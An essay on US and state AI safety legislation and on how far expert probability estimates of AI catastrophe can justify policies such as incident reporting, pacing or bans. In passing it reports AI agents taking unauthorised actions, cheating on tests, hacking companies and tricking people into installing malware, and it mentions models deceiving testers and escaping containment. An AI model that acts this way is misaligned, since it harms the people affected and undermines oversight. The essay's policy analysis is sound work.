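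The senator behind the MONITOR Act defers to experts most openly. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he wrote of experts and industry executives, "We must heed their call." He also admitted to being far from an expert. His lack of expertise is a good reason to take advice, but it doesn't settle which experts to listen to when they disagree. His press release of 3 December, carried by Targeted News Service, calls the development the bill covers the "most advanced--and most dangerous".

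The official purpose of *The FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is federal oversight of frontier AI, and its supporters mostly argue that time is short. According to Capitol Releases, co-sponsor Lori Trahan said that Congress "needs to act before the next major incident". In a release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Scott Peters credited researchers and other experts with improving the draft, which means they helped design the bill as well as make the case for it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that the bill, as introduced, would also have prevented states from passing new laws on some of the same subjects. Concern about AI can therefore lead to a law that strengthens some protections and blocks others.

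California used its experts more systematically. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill and asked a group led by two computer scientists and a former state supreme court justice to recommend a policy. The group proposed more transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and the legislature cited its work in the findings of SB 53. The findings mention concern about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but give no probability. The law also defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, a much lower threshold than most surveys use. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

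Incidents are good evidence for laws of this kind. OpenAI took months to discover or disclose many of its agents' unauthorised actions, which is a direct argument for compulsory incident reporting, whatever the chance of extinction. Incidents are weaker evidence for larger claims. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations told the Senate in September that the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts should make it clear that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" (ARI, 2026). The incidents make loss of control more plausible, but they don't show that it could be existential. The organisations' demands for binding standards and compulsory independent audits would make sense without that claim.

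In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, the sponsors of three state laws (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on companies to agree on a pacing framework that outsiders can verify. They wrote that coordinated pacing is "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe, and cited AI agents that cheated on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. Better containment might have prevented much of that, so these cases can't show that pacing is the only solution.

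Politicians have also linked the employees' statement to policies it doesn't mention. A week after it appeared, the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) supported the statement and called for mandatory rules, citing the recent hacking incidents. A bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides is closer to what the employees requested. Under the bill, a federal centre would track how far AI systems can improve themselves, and federal evaluators could ask companies how much of this work people no longer review.

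Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a more drastic bill in September. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that it would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A later Congress could repeal the ban, but a permanent ban needs a stronger justification than one that expires unless Congress renews it.

### From "10 percent" to a policy

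People who do use expert probabilities often move straight from the number to a policy. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Many experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more.
2. Their estimates are informative about the real risk.
3. Policy X would lower the risk.
4. The reduction is worth what X costs, and no alternative would do better.

Therefore the government should adopt X.

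The survey results support only the opening claim, and people often overstate even that. In one survey, 38 percent of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. This does not show that the chance is 10 percent. Most gave a lower number, and some may have been thinking of outcomes other than extinction.

Forecasters were not assessing whether a given policy would lower the risk. A slowdown might fail to do so if it produced no safety knowledge or if a less careful rival took the lead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes that if safety research is unproductive, staying within a strict risk limit can require years of delay, which would give a rival more time to catch up. An expert who thinks extinction is very likely might still oppose a particular slowdown for either reason.

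The cost of a policy determines how much the probability of catastrophe matters. US policymakers value a life at $10 million, which makes the lives of the country's 340 million people worth $3.4 quadrillion. A law on incident reporting that lowered the chance of everyone dying by one in a million would therefore be worth $3.4 billion, far more than it is likely to cost. Even a sceptic who put the risk at 0.1 percent should support the law if it removed a thousandth of that risk.

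Suppose that a halt to AI development cost the United States $600 billion a year, or about 2 percent of GDP, for 20 years. The $12 trillion total would be worth paying if the halt lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.35 percentage points. If the risk were 10 percent, the halt would only need to remove a small part of it. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent, it would have to remove over nine-tenths of the risk, and at the 0.12 percent estimated by the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, it could never be worth the cost. This calculation ignores other countries and future generations, which would favour the halt, and the diseases that AI might cure, which would count against it. Still, it suggests that expert estimates matter most for expensive policies, because cheap ones can be justified even if the estimates are badly wrong.

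Scher and colleagues do more than most to explain the steps from expert concern to policy. They describe how inspectors would enforce the treaty and concede that it would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian rule. Their judgement that racing towards superintelligence would be worse may be right, but it doesn't follow from a survey.

### Objections to using the estimates

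Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that estimates of the probability of extinction by AI have no sound basis. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident by counting accidents among similar drivers, but for extinction by AI there are no similar cases to count and no well-tested theory from which to calculate the risk. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and nobody can check whether they are good at predicting an event that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government needs reasons that reasonable people can accept before it restricts what people may do.

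A defender of the estimates can reply that a government that refuses to use a probability and waits is still acting as though the danger were below some threshold, with no better data for that assumption. This shows that governments need some judgement of the danger, but not that they should take it from a survey. Narayanan and Kapoor would choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Their objection seriously weakens the case for a legal limit of 1 percent a month, which depends on assessors being able to tell 0.8 percent from 1.1, but it has little effect on the case for a reporting law.

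Respondents and signatories also select themselves. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate by Andrew Trask, who divided each company's early signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" by its number of staff on LinkedIn. About 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's, or 4 percent overall. Employees who didn't sign don't necessarily disagree, since many may not have seen the statement or may have feared for their careers. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signatories chose to stay anonymous. The statement is therefore poor evidence of what a typical employee thinks. But it can still justify investigating the risk, just as a city would inspect a bridge that a few dozen senior engineers said might collapse, without first polling the rest of the department.

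Company leaders have interests of their own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to Sam Altman, OpenAI helped shape the language of the employees' statement. Warnings about powerful AI can advertise a company's products, and strict rules may be harder for smaller rivals to follow. The usual reply is that companies don't normally tell the public their product might kill everyone, so they probably mean it when they do. But a company stuck in a race could sincerely want rules that slow everybody down and also want the rules that suit it best.

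A company's interests are easier to see in its policy proposals than in its warnings. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. If he is right, lawmakers can take Anthropic's warnings seriously and still write a stricter law than it recommends.

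Another objection is that the same few people keep reappearing. Scher and colleagues support the claim of a broad consensus with the 2023 statement and then with separate quotations from Bengio, Amodei and Altman, who had all signed it. There is similar overlap in policy advice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) assesses how California is implementing SB 53. Its co-authors include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped to lead the group whose advice shaped the law, and Stephen Clare, who worked on the international AI safety report. Beyer's "growing chorus" may partly be the same people speaking more often, although some overlap is unavoidable in a small field and people who know a law well are useful judges of it.

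Expertise in AI is not expertise in policy. A researcher can know how a model learns to deceive its testers without knowing whether China would honour a treaty, or how to write a law that survives a court challenge. AI researchers can reply that lawmakers without technical help may write rules that companies can easily get around. Both points favour a division of labour, which many AI experts seem to accept. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set the thresholds for dangerous AI alone.

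### Expert judgement about a volcano

Regulators in other fields have also had to rely on expert estimates of events that may never happen. In the 1990s the US Department of Energy wanted to bury nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, an area with several young volcanoes. It asked ten specialists how likely it was that molten rock would break into the tunnels. They attended workshops, went on field trips, questioned one another's models and wrote down the reasons for their estimates. Their estimates averaged about 1 in 70 million a year.

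A later federal rule allowed the department to ignore any event with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance in 10,000 years, or about 1 in 100 million a year. The experts' average was slightly above that limit, so the department had to show what an eruption would do to the waste. Their plausible values ranged from far below the limit to about five times the limit. Regulators can therefore use expert estimates despite wide uncertainty, even when a rule sets a numerical limit.

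The volcano experts had several advantages over people who estimate the risk of extinction from AI. They could date old lava and count past eruptions. They estimated the risk of one precisely defined event, and other specialists calculated its effects on the waste and on people living nearby. Crossing the limit required the department to do more analysis, but didn't automatically stop the project.

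AI regulators could ask experts how likely it is that a particular model will escape containment within a month, or that a filter will fail against a skilled attacker, instead of asking for the overall chance of extinction. A high estimate could trigger more testing instead of an immediate ban. Experts could make many such forecasts and find out fairly soon how accurate they are.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1996 guidance on expert judgement in nuclear waste projects states that such judgement should not replace data an applicant could reasonably obtain. AI companies already have many of the test results and incident records that outside experts lack. A regulator following this principle would ask the companies for those records before asking outside experts to estimate what they contain.
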